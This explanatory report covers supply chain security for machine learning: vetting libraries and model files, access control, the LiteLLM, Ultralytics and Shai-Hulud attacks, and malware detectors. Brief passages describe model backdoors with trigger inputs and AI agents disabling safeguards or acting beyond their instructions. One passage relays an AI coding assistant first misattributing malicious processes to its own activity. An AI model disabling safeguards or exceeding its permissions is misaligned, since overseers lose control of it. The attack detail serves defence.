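# Vetting machine learning libraries and limiting access to AI systems

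## What do library vetting and access control protect?

Library vetting means checking third-party software and downloaded model files before running them. Access control means limiting which people and programs can reach a computer system and what each can do there. Both are long-standing parts of computer security. AI developers rely heavily on both because outsiders wrote most of the code they run, and the machines running it often hold training data, finished models and the passwords to other systems.

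Some attackers target these machines for passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Others want the model's training data, the model itself, or free use of expensive processors. An attacker may also want to influence how the model behaves once people rely on it. What an attacker can reach depends on the stage of the project.

### From first installation to a running service

Suppose three engineers at an insurance company want a program that sorts customers' e-mails by urgency. One of them first installs PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training models, on her laptop. PyTorch comes as a package, a reusable unit of software with a name and a version number. She types one command, and an installer fetches the package from PyPI, the main Python registry, which is a public service that distributes packages. The installer also fetches the other packages PyTorch needs,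 called its dependencies, and the packages those need in turn, called transitive dependencies, without asking her about any of them.

PyPI receives roughly 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), far too many for its staff to read. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the maintainers of a Python package build the installable file themselves, on their own machines or on a hosted service, and then upload it. The source code that volunteers read on a site such as GitHub can therefore differ from the file that users install.

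An attacker would look first for credentials on that laptop, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a user's identity to a computer system. An engineer usually has several, including one for the company's code, one for its cloud account and perhaps one for publishing on PyPI. Malicious code in a package can copy them during installation.

Training a language model from scratch would cost more than the project is worth, so the team downloads a ready-made one from Hugging Face, the usual place for sharing models. The download is mainly a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some file formats can also contain code that the computer runs while opening the file, so an attacker could use a model to get into the machine, just as they could use a package.

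The downloaded model may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which an image model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it. A trigger phrase could similarly make an e-mail sorter misclassify a message.

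The engineers then train the model further on 200,000 old e-mails that staff have labelled as urgent or not. The training pipeline is the code, data, machines and permissions that produce the trained model. The e-mails contain names, medical details and bank accounts, and any thief who reaches the pipeline can take them. Large AI developers face the same risk through their suppliers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor, which provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

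Someone with access to the labels could also change them, marking one kind of complaint as never urgent, and the model would learn the error. Other attackers want only to use the processors. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers published tampered versions of Ultralytics, an image recognition package, that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers whose applications used the package reported the problem when they found the miners running.

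Once the sorter works, the company hands it to a build and release pipeline (often called CI/CD), which automatically tests, builds and publishes software. The pipeline needs its own credentials because it publishes without a person operating it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, observe that a single such system may publish packages, export models and deploy the live service's settings. An attacker who controls the pipeline can put malicious code into an official release, which will still carry a valid signature because the legitimate system produced it.

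Finally, the model runs on a server that holds its weights in memory and processes new e-mails from the company's mail system all day. Smith and Ingram add that some attackers may only want the system to work badly, and can slow it down or flood it with false alarms. If the model marked half of all e-mails as urgent, staff would soon go back to reading them in order of arrival. The weights matter least to this company, which could retrain the sorter in a few days. But developers of the most capable models invest enormous sums to produce their weights, and a thief who copies them avoids that expense.

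### Why vetting and access control need each other

An operating system grants permissions to a whole process (a running program), regardless of who wrote each part of its code. When the training program loads a library, the library's code runs in the same process, and Python does not isolate it. The library can therefore read every file the program can read, use the same credentials, and open the same network connections. A package for drawing charts can read the same customer e-mails as the training code, although it needs none of them.

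A malicious library gives its author whatever access the process running it has. The harm therefore depends on how the company had already limited that access. The author gains little if the training job can read only one folder and cannot connect to outside addresses, but gains control of the company's whole cloud service if an engineer ran the job under an account that administers it.

Attackers can, in turn, use stolen access to corrupt libraries. Solarin and colleagues describe two ways a genuine package turns malicious. In a build compromise, the attacker subverts the tools or scripts the maintainer uses to build the file. In a publishing compromise, the attacker obtains the maintainer's credentials and uploads a malicious file directly. Choosing reputable packages gives little protection against either, because the package's name, maintainer and long track record are all real.

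PyPI reports that most malware on its registry arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI providers, the attackers instead injected malware into a package already in wide use. Such malware collects credentials from the machines that install it, and attackers can use any that work on PyPI or GitHub to corrupt more packages. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it yields new credentials.

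Such an attack could spread through the insurance company. Suppose the engineer also maintains a small public package for reading e-mail attachments and keeps the token for publishing it on her laptop. She installs a corrupted dependency, the malware steals the token, and within the hour strangers are installing a corrupted version of her package. Vetting might have stopped the attack when she installed the dependency. If the token had existed only inside the release pipeline or had expired after a few minutes, access control might still have kept the attack from spreading.

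Neither vetting nor access control is sufficient alone, even when done well. A training job must read the training data, so no set of permissions can withhold that data from a malicious library running inside the job. The company can only keep the library out or block the data from leaving. Vetting finds only what its designers thought to look for, so some malicious code will pass, and permissions then limit what that code can reach.

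### Who might attack

Opportunistic criminals want money for little effort and do not much care who their victims are. They put malicious code where many people will install it and take whatever it yields. The cryptocurrency mining programs in Ultralytics fit this pattern because they could make money on any machine with a processor.

Organised groups plan further ahead and use one compromise to prepare the next. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a single campaign, which it links to a group known as TeamPCP, from the compromise of a security scanner on 19 March 2026 to that of a package for telephone services on 27 March, with several other developer tools compromised in between. Datadog sells security software, and the link between the incidents rests on its own investigation. Even so, eight days is a short time to compromise so many projects, and it leaves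 defenders little time to react to one incident before the next.

Insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers' staff who already hold valid credentials. Checking outside code does not stop insiders who write harmful code themselves, so protection against them depends on access control. This means giving each person only the access that the task needs, which security engineers call least privilege, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes.

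State intelligence services have the most money and staff of any attacker. They can spend years on one target, recruit an insider, or combine several methods where a criminal would move on to an easier victim. Few companies could defend against everything such an attacker might try, so RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of AI systems from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker each level should withstand.

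AI agents differ from human attackers. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out, for example by running commands or installing packages. It doesn't need to break in, because its operator gave it credentials, and it can do damage without any hostile purpose, for example by switching off a safeguard that prevents it from finishing its task. Smith and Ingram concentrate on agents that outsiders manipulate, and warn that a malicious request can lead an agent with terminal access to execute code. An agent may also act outside its instructions with no outsider involved. In both cases, the agent's permissions limit the harm it can do.

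### What sets machine learning work apart

Nearly all modern software depends on outside packages. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 Python packages, found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, counting a package each time it appears in the tree. AI systems combine many software projects. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference collection of 48 open-source projects, all with documented use in production, that covers every function from gathering data to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those through every level yields 11,508 packages. For each line of code an operator of this collection picks directly, nearly four more arrive through dependencies.

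The insurance company would use a fraction of this, and few organisations run exactly these 48 projects. The count is also too low for the 48 projects themselves, because it omits the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) treats each maintainer account in a dependency tree as a separate point of trust, because whoever takes over one account could send code to every user downstream. Developers of language models do not seem to watch their dependencies closely. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models and found 388 third-party packages. Of the repositories that listed their dependencies in a file, 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Only 17.3% of all the repositories had adopted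 a change that addressed a vulnerability. Most of these flaws are accidental, so the figures measure neglect rather than attacks, but a team that overlooks published flaws is unlikely to notice one that an attacker has planted.

Many machine learning packages are also hard to inspect. Heavy arithmetic runs too slowly in plain Python, so maintainers write it in languages such as C++ and ship it as compiled machine code, which people cannot easily read. Python's installer prefers these ready-made files, called wheels, when they exist. Some wheels include copies of libraries from other projects. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* that about 2% of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI bundle shared libraries in this way, but that these packages affect 28% of the registry through dependencies.

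One example is scppin, a package that depends on igraph, which contains a copy of the text-processing library libxml2 with a known flaw. Installing scppin also installs the flawed copy. The operating system's package manager does not track that copy, so a routine system update leaves it in place.

Model files add a kind of dependency that ordinary software lacks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them in use across more than 5,000 repositories. One was a sentiment classifier, similar to the insurance company's e-mail sorter, with over 655,000 downloads and references in 449 repositories. The recurring patterns of code around the flagged models included no step that verified where a model came from. The count depends on the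 accuracy of automated scanners, and a name in a repository does not prove that anyone loaded the file, but it does show that developers have built on these models despite a public warning.

A compromise can do more harm when machines are shared. GPUs, the processors that do most of the training, are expensive, so organisations pool them in clusters under scheduling software such as Slurm or Kubernetes, and many jobs start from the same prepared software image. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a change to a shared image from the chip maker NVIDIA alters training jobs and live services at the same time. A malicious change would also affect both. Where jobs share storage too, a bad package installed by one researcher may reach a colleague's data unless the administrators have separated the two.

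Research habits make this harder to control, since trying a new method often means installing the code that came with it, along with dependencies new to the team. There are few good measurements of how often researchers do this. The closest figure comes from PyPI, which estimated from download rates during the March attack that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version instead of one the user had fixed in advance. Some of those installations were made by automated systems, so the estimate is not a measure of researchers' behavior in particular. For this one popular library, though, a malicious release could enter almost half of new installations without anyone deciding to upgrade.

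## How do machine learning libraries get compromised?

Attackers compromise a library by putting harmful code into the files its users install. Some imitate the library's name, or get an installer to choose their file over the real one. Others tamper with the system that builds the releases, or publish with a stolen credential. Since 2025, some malware has also spread from one library to the next by stealing credentials and automatically publishing with them.

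### Malicious code and vulnerable code

Vulnerable code contains an unintended mistake, such as the flaw in the copy of libxml2 that comes with scppin. The mistake does no harm until someone sends the program an input that triggers it, and many programs never accept such input from outsiders. Malicious code doesn't need a triggering input, because its author wrote it to do harm as soon as it runs.

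Compromised libraries also need a different remedy from vulnerable ones. A newer version usually fixes a vulnerability, but the newest version of a compromised library is often the harmful one, so users have to go back to an older release. Deleting the malicious package is not enough, because the malware may already have copied passwords and keys. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, circulated the official advisory on the LiteLLM attack. The advisory recommended that anyone who had installed and run the package assume their credentials may have leaked, and revoke them.

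Security databases do not fully separate malicious releases from vulnerabilities. The LiteLLM advisory has an identifier with the prefix MAL, for malware. But The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that malicious releases of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, have a CVE number, the usual identifier for a vulnerability. For a team that checks its software against published advisories, the label matters less than how soon the advisory appears. The LiteLLM advisory appeared at 16:15 UTC on 24 March 2026, more than five and a half hours after the first malicious upload.

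### Misleading package names

An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that users might type by mistake or take for official. In January 2025 the security company Positive Technologies found two PyPI packages, deepseeek and deepseekai, that posed as tools for using the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The packages copied users' environment variables, which are settings passed to running programs and often include keys to paid services. PyPI removed both packages quickly, after a little over 200 downloads. Attackers can also register the non-existent package names that language models sometimes recommend.

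Dependency confusion affects even people who type every package name correctly, whereas a look-alike package reaches only those who pick the wrong name. It becomes possible when a project keeps a package on its own server and nobody has registered that package's name on the public registry.

In December 2022, an outsider compromised installations of PyTorch's experimental nightly builds. PyTorch's developers published these builds on their own server, and the builds needed a package called torchtriton from the same server. The outsider uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. Users who installed a nightly build set pip, Python's standard installer, to search PyTorch's server in addition to PyPI. When pip has several sources, it pools all the candidates for a package and takes the best match, normally the one with the highest version number. Between 25 and 30 December, Linux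 users who installed the nightly build through pip received the malicious package.

The malicious copy of PyTorch's dependency could read files in the user's home folder and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It ran only if a program imported the triton module, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version of PyTorch did not use the package. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI as a placeholder. Registering a name is free, so any organisation with private packages can take the same precaution.

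### Tampering with the build

In December 2024, an attacker inserted cryptocurrency miners into Ultralytics through the project's build and release pipeline. Whenever an outsider proposed a change on GitHub, the project ran an automated task with some of its own permissions. The task inserted the name of the outsider's branch (a separate line of work) into a command. The attacker chose a branch name that was itself a command, and the task executed it.

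From there the attacker altered the build cache, where the pipeline saves files from one run to reuse in the next. The project's own release process then packaged the miner and published it. A few days later the attacker published two more malicious versions using an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

PyPI now advises maintainers to avoid pull_request_target, the GitHub trigger that starts such tasks, and to keep names and titles chosen by strangers out of commands. The advice has spread slowly. Attackers exploited the same trigger at Trivy, a security scanner, in February 2026 and at TanStack in May.

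### LiteLLM: from a security scanner to a stolen token

In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the attackers published under the project's own name with a credential they had probably taken from its build pipeline, so they did not need to change the project's source code. They appear to have reached the pipeline through Trivy, a scanner for known vulnerabilities that Aqua Security maintains and many projects run automatically.

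CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 27 February, when an intruder stole credentials through the vulnerable Trivy workflow. The Trivy team began replacing the credentials on 1 March but did not revoke them all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* includes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as the team issued them.

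On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. CloudSEK, a security vendor, found 105 added lines that searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so a team watching the job would have seen it finish as usual.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy on CircleCI, a hosted build service. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in that setup. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the pipeline could pick up the compromised one. Every step of the pipeline shared a single environment. That environment also contained permanent credentials for publishing on PyPI and two container registries. A scanner that needed only to read source code could therefore also read the token for releasing the product. It could not have done so from a separate environment. A token that expired within minutes would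 have been useless by 24 March, unless the upload came almost immediately after the scan.

This account is the best available explanation, but the link between the malicious scanner and the upload is unproven. CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the record of the build job that ran the scanner, or a log connecting a stolen token to the upload. LiteLLM's wording grew firmer over three days, from "believed" to "present understanding", while it was still working with outside investigators. The official advisory states the connection as fact.

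### Two versions and a startup file

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first contained malicious code in proxy_server.py, which runs LiteLLM as a gateway between other programs and AI providers. The second had the same code and another file, litellm_init.pth.

Files ending in .pth sit in the folder where Python keeps installed packages and list other folders where Python should look for code. For compatibility with old software, Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". According to the documentation for Python's *site* module, this happens every time Python starts, whether or not the program uses the package that installed the file. If an engineer at the insurance company had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 for one project and then run an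 unrelated script in the same environment, running the script would have started the malware.

Python's developers are phasing this feature out. From version 3.15 they discourage import lines in .pth files, and later versions will ignore those lines. The replacement, a .start file, names a function instead of containing a line of code, but Python still calls that function at every start. The change may make startup code easier to inspect, but attackers can still use it to run their own code. Attackers used a startup mechanism again when they compromised LiteLLM a second time in October 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

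According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware then gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command history, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. On a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and start a container with full privileges on every machine, so one bad installation could have spread across a whole shared cluster.

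But the attackers had made a mistake. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. About 11,000 processes froze an engineer's laptop at FutureSearch, an AI research company. A plug-in in his code editor depended on LiteLLM and had fetched the newest version, without his asking for it, six minutes after it was uploaded.

The transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that the AI coding assistant first attributed the processes to its own ordinary activity and found the malicious file only after the user pressed it to keep looking. FutureSearch presents the case as evidence that AI tools let people without security training report attacks faster, and the user did report this one within about an hour of the crash. But he started looking only because of a programming error in the malware, and a more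 careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### When the malware ran and how long it was available

According to PyPI's incident report, the malware ran on installation, but according to the advisory, it ran when a program imported any module from the package. Differences between the two versions explain most of this discrepancy. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway component, which fits the location of the code. A developer who installed that version but never used the gateway was probably unaffected. The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started.

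FutureSearch also claims that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware, because pip is a Python program, but this is doubtful. Python reads startup files as it starts, and pip is already running when it installs a new one. The malware would have run during installation only if pip had then launched another Python process, as it does when it builds some other package from source. Otherwise it would have run when the next Python program started. On a busy build server that may be seconds later, so a team that installed 1.82.8 should still treat the machine as exposed.

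The two versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, and for 46 minutes according to FutureSearch's later analysis, in which PyPI blocked the files at 11:25. PyPI puts the time at 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about three hours.

FutureSearch's transcript shows that the short figures are wrong. At 11:58 the engineer had a fresh copy of 1.82.8 downloaded from PyPI to confirm his finding, and it contained the malicious file. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from 10:39. Adding PyPI's total to the same starting time puts the block at about 13:11. A team that checked its old build logs for only the first 40 minutes would therefore miss most of the period. LiteLLM asks users to check installations made up to 16:00,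 which is safer than relying on its estimate.

### How many installations fetched the malicious versions

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions before it blocked them. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 covers only the first 46 minutes, so about 72,000 downloads would have come in the remaining hour and three quarters.

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned by comparing this total with normal traffic. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. That is roughly 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, of which 119,000 is 46%. The low and high ends of the weekly range give 53% and 39%. Nearly every installation that accepted a new version within minutes or hours of its release was unpinned, meaning it was not restricted to a fixed version.

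The result depends on the traffic figure used. Snyk's figure of 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day would lower the share to about a third. A weekly average may also be too high or too low for a Tuesday morning. One automated system can download a package many times, so the 119,000 downloads may have infected fewer than 119,000 computers.

Many of those installations probably came through other packages. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. The most common version requirement, used by 1,388 packages, set a minimum but no maximum. An engineering team can protect its own builds with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency. But the lock file does not apply when other people install a library that the team publishes, so they can still get any version the library's looser requirements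 allow. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, which uses pinned dependencies.

Some teams instead use a dependency cooldown, which blocks new versions until a set time after their release. Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions.

### Malware that publishes itself

In the LiteLLM attack, people apparently chose the next target and uploaded the malicious files. A worm automates this by stealing publishing credentials from an infected machine, finding the packages their owner can publish, and releasing infected versions of them. The first such worm to attract wide attention, Shai-Hulud, infected more than 180 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026).

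The worm suits npm because an npm package can specify a command that the installer runs before installation. A prebuilt Python wheel can't do this, which helps explain why LiteLLM's attackers used a startup file instead.

In May 2026 a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud hit packages from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking model output. The campaign affected npm and PyPI, and its targets included mistralai, the package that programs use to call Mistral's models. The Hacker News reported that the attackers altered Mistral's npm packages so that a command launched a credential stealer before installation. The stealer searched for keys to cloud services, AI tools and build systems. It could also attach itself to the common coding programs Claude Code and Visual Studio Code so that it ran again whenever the developer opened them.

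The attackers compromised TanStack in the same campaign without stealing a stored npm token. They got their code into the project's GitHub pipeline through the trigger described above and a poisoned build cache. They then took a short-lived identity token from the pipeline's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Short-lived tokens prevent attackers from using a stolen credential weeks later, but give little protection when the attackers are already inside the pipeline that receives them.

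The same month, someone published the source code of a version of the worm. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, then offered $1,000 in a contest for the largest supply chain attack using the code. The organisers scored entries by the download counts of the compromised packages, which gave entrants a reason to target the most popular libraries.

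Another variant, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traced it to the compromised maintainer of keyv, a data storage library with over 600 million downloads a month, and counted more than 400 infected packages. On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported a related compromise of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolation.

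Tensorlake's isolation did not protect its customers from this attack. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran during installation, and developers install the package on their own computers and build servers, outside the isolated area. The malware then tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim controlled.

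Researchers detected the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after it was published. The package has around 12,000 downloads a week, so at that rate about 13 people or systems would have downloaded the release by then. A worm can still spread from so few victims, because any one of them may be able to publish a far more popular package.

The malware also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen. If a victim revoked one, which is the usual response to a theft, the malware could under some conditions delete the files in the victim's home folder. Victims therefore have reason to disconnect the infected machine before revoking anything.

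### The victims and the arrests

On 26 August 2026, Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). No court has ruled on the allegations. At a press conference, police did not rule out further arrests, and the FBI's representative mentioned active investigations in several countries (ramimac.me, 2026, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*).

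Police estimate that the campaign potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put the worldwide cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates cover the whole campaign, and police declined to name victims. Vicens reported for Reuters, citing a July FBI advisory, that some of the businesses later faced extortion. TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

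CloudSEK examined evidence from more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines that were potentially exposed in the LiteLLM attack alone. KrebsOnSecurity cites CloudSEK as finding that the attack took secrets from that many organisations, but CloudSEK explicitly separates exposure from confirmed theft. The 2,500 is best read as the number of organisations with reason to check their systems. The number from which the attackers took credentials remains unknown.

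It is also unclear how far the arrests will reduce the threat. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, believes TeamPCP only copied the original Shai-Hulud worm, and nobody has identified who wrote it. He judged the group not especially sophisticated and thought its strength was quickly using techniques that others had published. Those techniques and the worm's code are still public, and the Tensorlake compromise came six weeks after the arrests.

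## How can a team check a library before using it?

A team can check a library in about ten steps, starting with a list of the software the team already runs and ending with a short wait before accepting new releases. Some steps examine the library, while others ensure that every computer installs the file the team examined. Few teams take every step for every package, but most are worth taking for a package that will run beside customer data and cloud credentials.

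Suppose the insurance company wants its e-mail sorter to pass difficult messages to a commercial language model, and an engineer proposes using LiteLLM to connect the two.

### Listing what the team already runs

The team begins with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program and their versions. Tools can generate one from an installed environment, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. When someone reports a malicious release, the team can use the list to find out within minutes whether it has that version and where, though the list doesn't block anything itself.

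Many AI projects keep poor records of the libraries a team would need to check. Of the 52 language model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, only 30 had a file listing their dependencies. Those files averaged 11.9 entries, while the code in an average repository imported 39 packages, counting the modules that come with Python.

A list generated from the installed environment is more complete, but it can omit libraries copied inside other packages, such as the copy of libxml2 in scppin. It also omits whatever engineers install outside the project. The FutureSearch engineer whose laptop froze would not have found LiteLLM in his project's list, because a plug-in in his code editor had downloaded it.

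### Deciding whether to add the package

A package that the team never installs can't harm it, even through an undiscovered attack. Skipping a package also keeps out its transitive dependencies. If the e-mail sorter will only ever use one AI provider, a few lines of code that send a web request may be enough, since LiteLLM's main attraction is that it connects to many providers.

Liu and colleagues found that 60.1% of the packages in their sample appeared in only one of the 52 repositories. Some are probably specialised tools with no substitute, but others may be conveniences a team could do without.

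The drawback is that the team must then write and maintain the code itself, and that code can have flaws too. Hardly anyone should write their own encryption, and the insurance company can't realistically rewrite PyTorch.

### Looking up known vulnerabilities

A team can check the name and version of a package and each of its dependencies against public vulnerability databases. Tools such as pip-audit do this in seconds and usually list a version that fixes any flaw they find.

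Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison across their whole sample. They extracted package names from each repository's import statements, matched them with a database run by the security company Snyk, and collected 890 vulnerabilities. To see how maintainers responded, they searched the repositories' histories for security terms and read 914 accepted changes, 100 of which dealt with real vulnerabilities. The two researchers who labelled the changes agreed closely, with a kappa score of 0.859 (1 is perfect agreement).

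Their figure of 75.8% for repositories that list a vulnerable version does not correspond to a whole number of the 30 repositories with a dependency file, so the researchers may have used a slightly different total. A program may also list a vulnerable version without ever running the flawed code, and the most common type of flaw only allowed an attacker to crash or stall a program. The low share of repositories with security fixes may be an underestimate, because a keyword search would miss upgrades that maintainers made without mentioning security.

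A more serious limit is that lookups can't find a flaw until it becomes public. Half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Lookups are also too slow to catch a new attack. The LiteLLM advisory, for example, appeared only after PyPI had blocked the malicious files.

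### Scanning the code without running it

A static scanner reads a package's files and looks for signs of malicious code, so it can flag a release that no database lists. Some scanners, such as GuardDog, a free tool from Datadog for Python and JavaScript packages, use fixed rules to check for known signs. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* acknowledges that such tools work only when a rule exists for the signs the attacker's code shows.

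Other scanners learn from examples. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues trained one on MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. Their program counts features such as calls to 215 sensitive functions, including those that run commands or open network connections. It also looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading files and then contacting a server. A model made of many small decision trees turns these counts into a score.

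With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless packages, the best model found 95.3% of the malicious ones, while GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, found 6.6%. The comparison may be a little unfair to GuardDog, because a detector with an adjustable score is easier to fit to that limit than a set of fixed rules. Even so, 6.6% is too low for a team to rely on rules alone.

The researchers then disguised the malicious packages without changing what they did, for example by encoding their web addresses. Detection fell from 95.3% to 24.3%. Training the model on some disguised packages raised detection to 86.8%, but the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training, and an attacker who invents a new kind would probably evade detection more often.

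A scanner also has to read the whole package. Of 92 malicious packages that the final detector found on PyPI, only 35 had the harmful code in setup.py, the traditional installation script. The researchers left out packages without source code, so their study offers little evidence about compiled files, which are very common in machine learning. Model files need their own scanners.

### Running the package in a sandbox

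A team can install the package in a sandbox, an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, then run it and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because the package must eventually do something to cause harm.

Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026), in *eDySec*, trained detectors on such recordings. Their dataset covers 14,271 PyPI packages, 7,127 of them malicious, with 36 measurements of each package's behaviour during and after installation. They compared ten kinds of neural network, using 70% of the packages for training, 15% for choosing among the models and 15% for the final test. They preferred a fairly simple network that needed only 17 of the measurements. On the 2,141 test packages, it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless ones (6 packages) and missed about 1% of the malicious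 ones (11 packages).

Models that used only installation events had an F1 score of about 0.80, compared with 0.99 for models that used all the recordings. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and the best score is 1.) The most informative signal was process activity, such as a package starting other programs.

A sandbox test reveals only what a package does during the test. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway component, so a test that installed the package and imported something else would have missed it. Other malware runs only at certain times or in certain countries. The insurance team should therefore run the package as the e-mail sorter would use it, with fake messages and credentials, and leave it running for a while.

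### Why most alerts can be false

Malicious packages are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce as many false alerts as true ones. Suppose PyPI gets 750 new projects a day, 1% of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious projects but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it would flag about 7 malicious projects and 7 harmless ones, so about half its alerts would be false.

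Montaruli and colleagues' detector did worse on real uploads. They ran it on 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, again with a 1% false alarm rate. It found 246 of the 354 malicious releases (69%) and raised 1,210 false alarms, so about five in six alerts were wrong.

The main reason was that only 0.3% of the releases were malicious. Even if the detector had still caught 95% of them, nearly four in five alerts would have been false. The true detection rate may also be below 69%, because the researchers counted only the malicious releases found in public databases or in their own checks of flagged packages, which leaves out any malware that everyone missed.

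The same arithmetic applies to eDySec, whose six false alarms look negligible because about half the packages in its test were malicious. If its error rates stayed the same where 0.3% of releases are malicious, it would raise about two false alerts for every true one.

A team can make a detector stricter or more sensitive by changing the score at which it raises an alert. Montaruli and colleagues retrained theirs with the 2024 releases and tested it on 91,949 later ones, from 37 days in spring 2025. They reported these results at different settings:

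| Limit on false alarms | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 69% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for such alerts, according to earlier interviews the researchers cite. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. The 0.1% setting would produce about two false alarms a day, which the maintainers would have time to check, but it would miss more than half of the malware.

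A company can choose a much more sensitive setting because it watches far fewer packages. The researchers also tried the detector on the 584 Python dependencies of a large software company, which had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the 10% setting it raised 46 false alarms, or slightly more than one a day, which would be a manageable workload for the insurance company. No attack hit any of those packages during the trial, so nobody knows whether the detector would have caught one.

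### Reading the code and checking the maintainers

A reviewer can check whether a package does anything its purpose doesn't require, such as a charting library that reads SSH keys. Reviewers can rarely read all the code, so they would start with installation scripts, startup files and any code that runs commands or contacts other machines.

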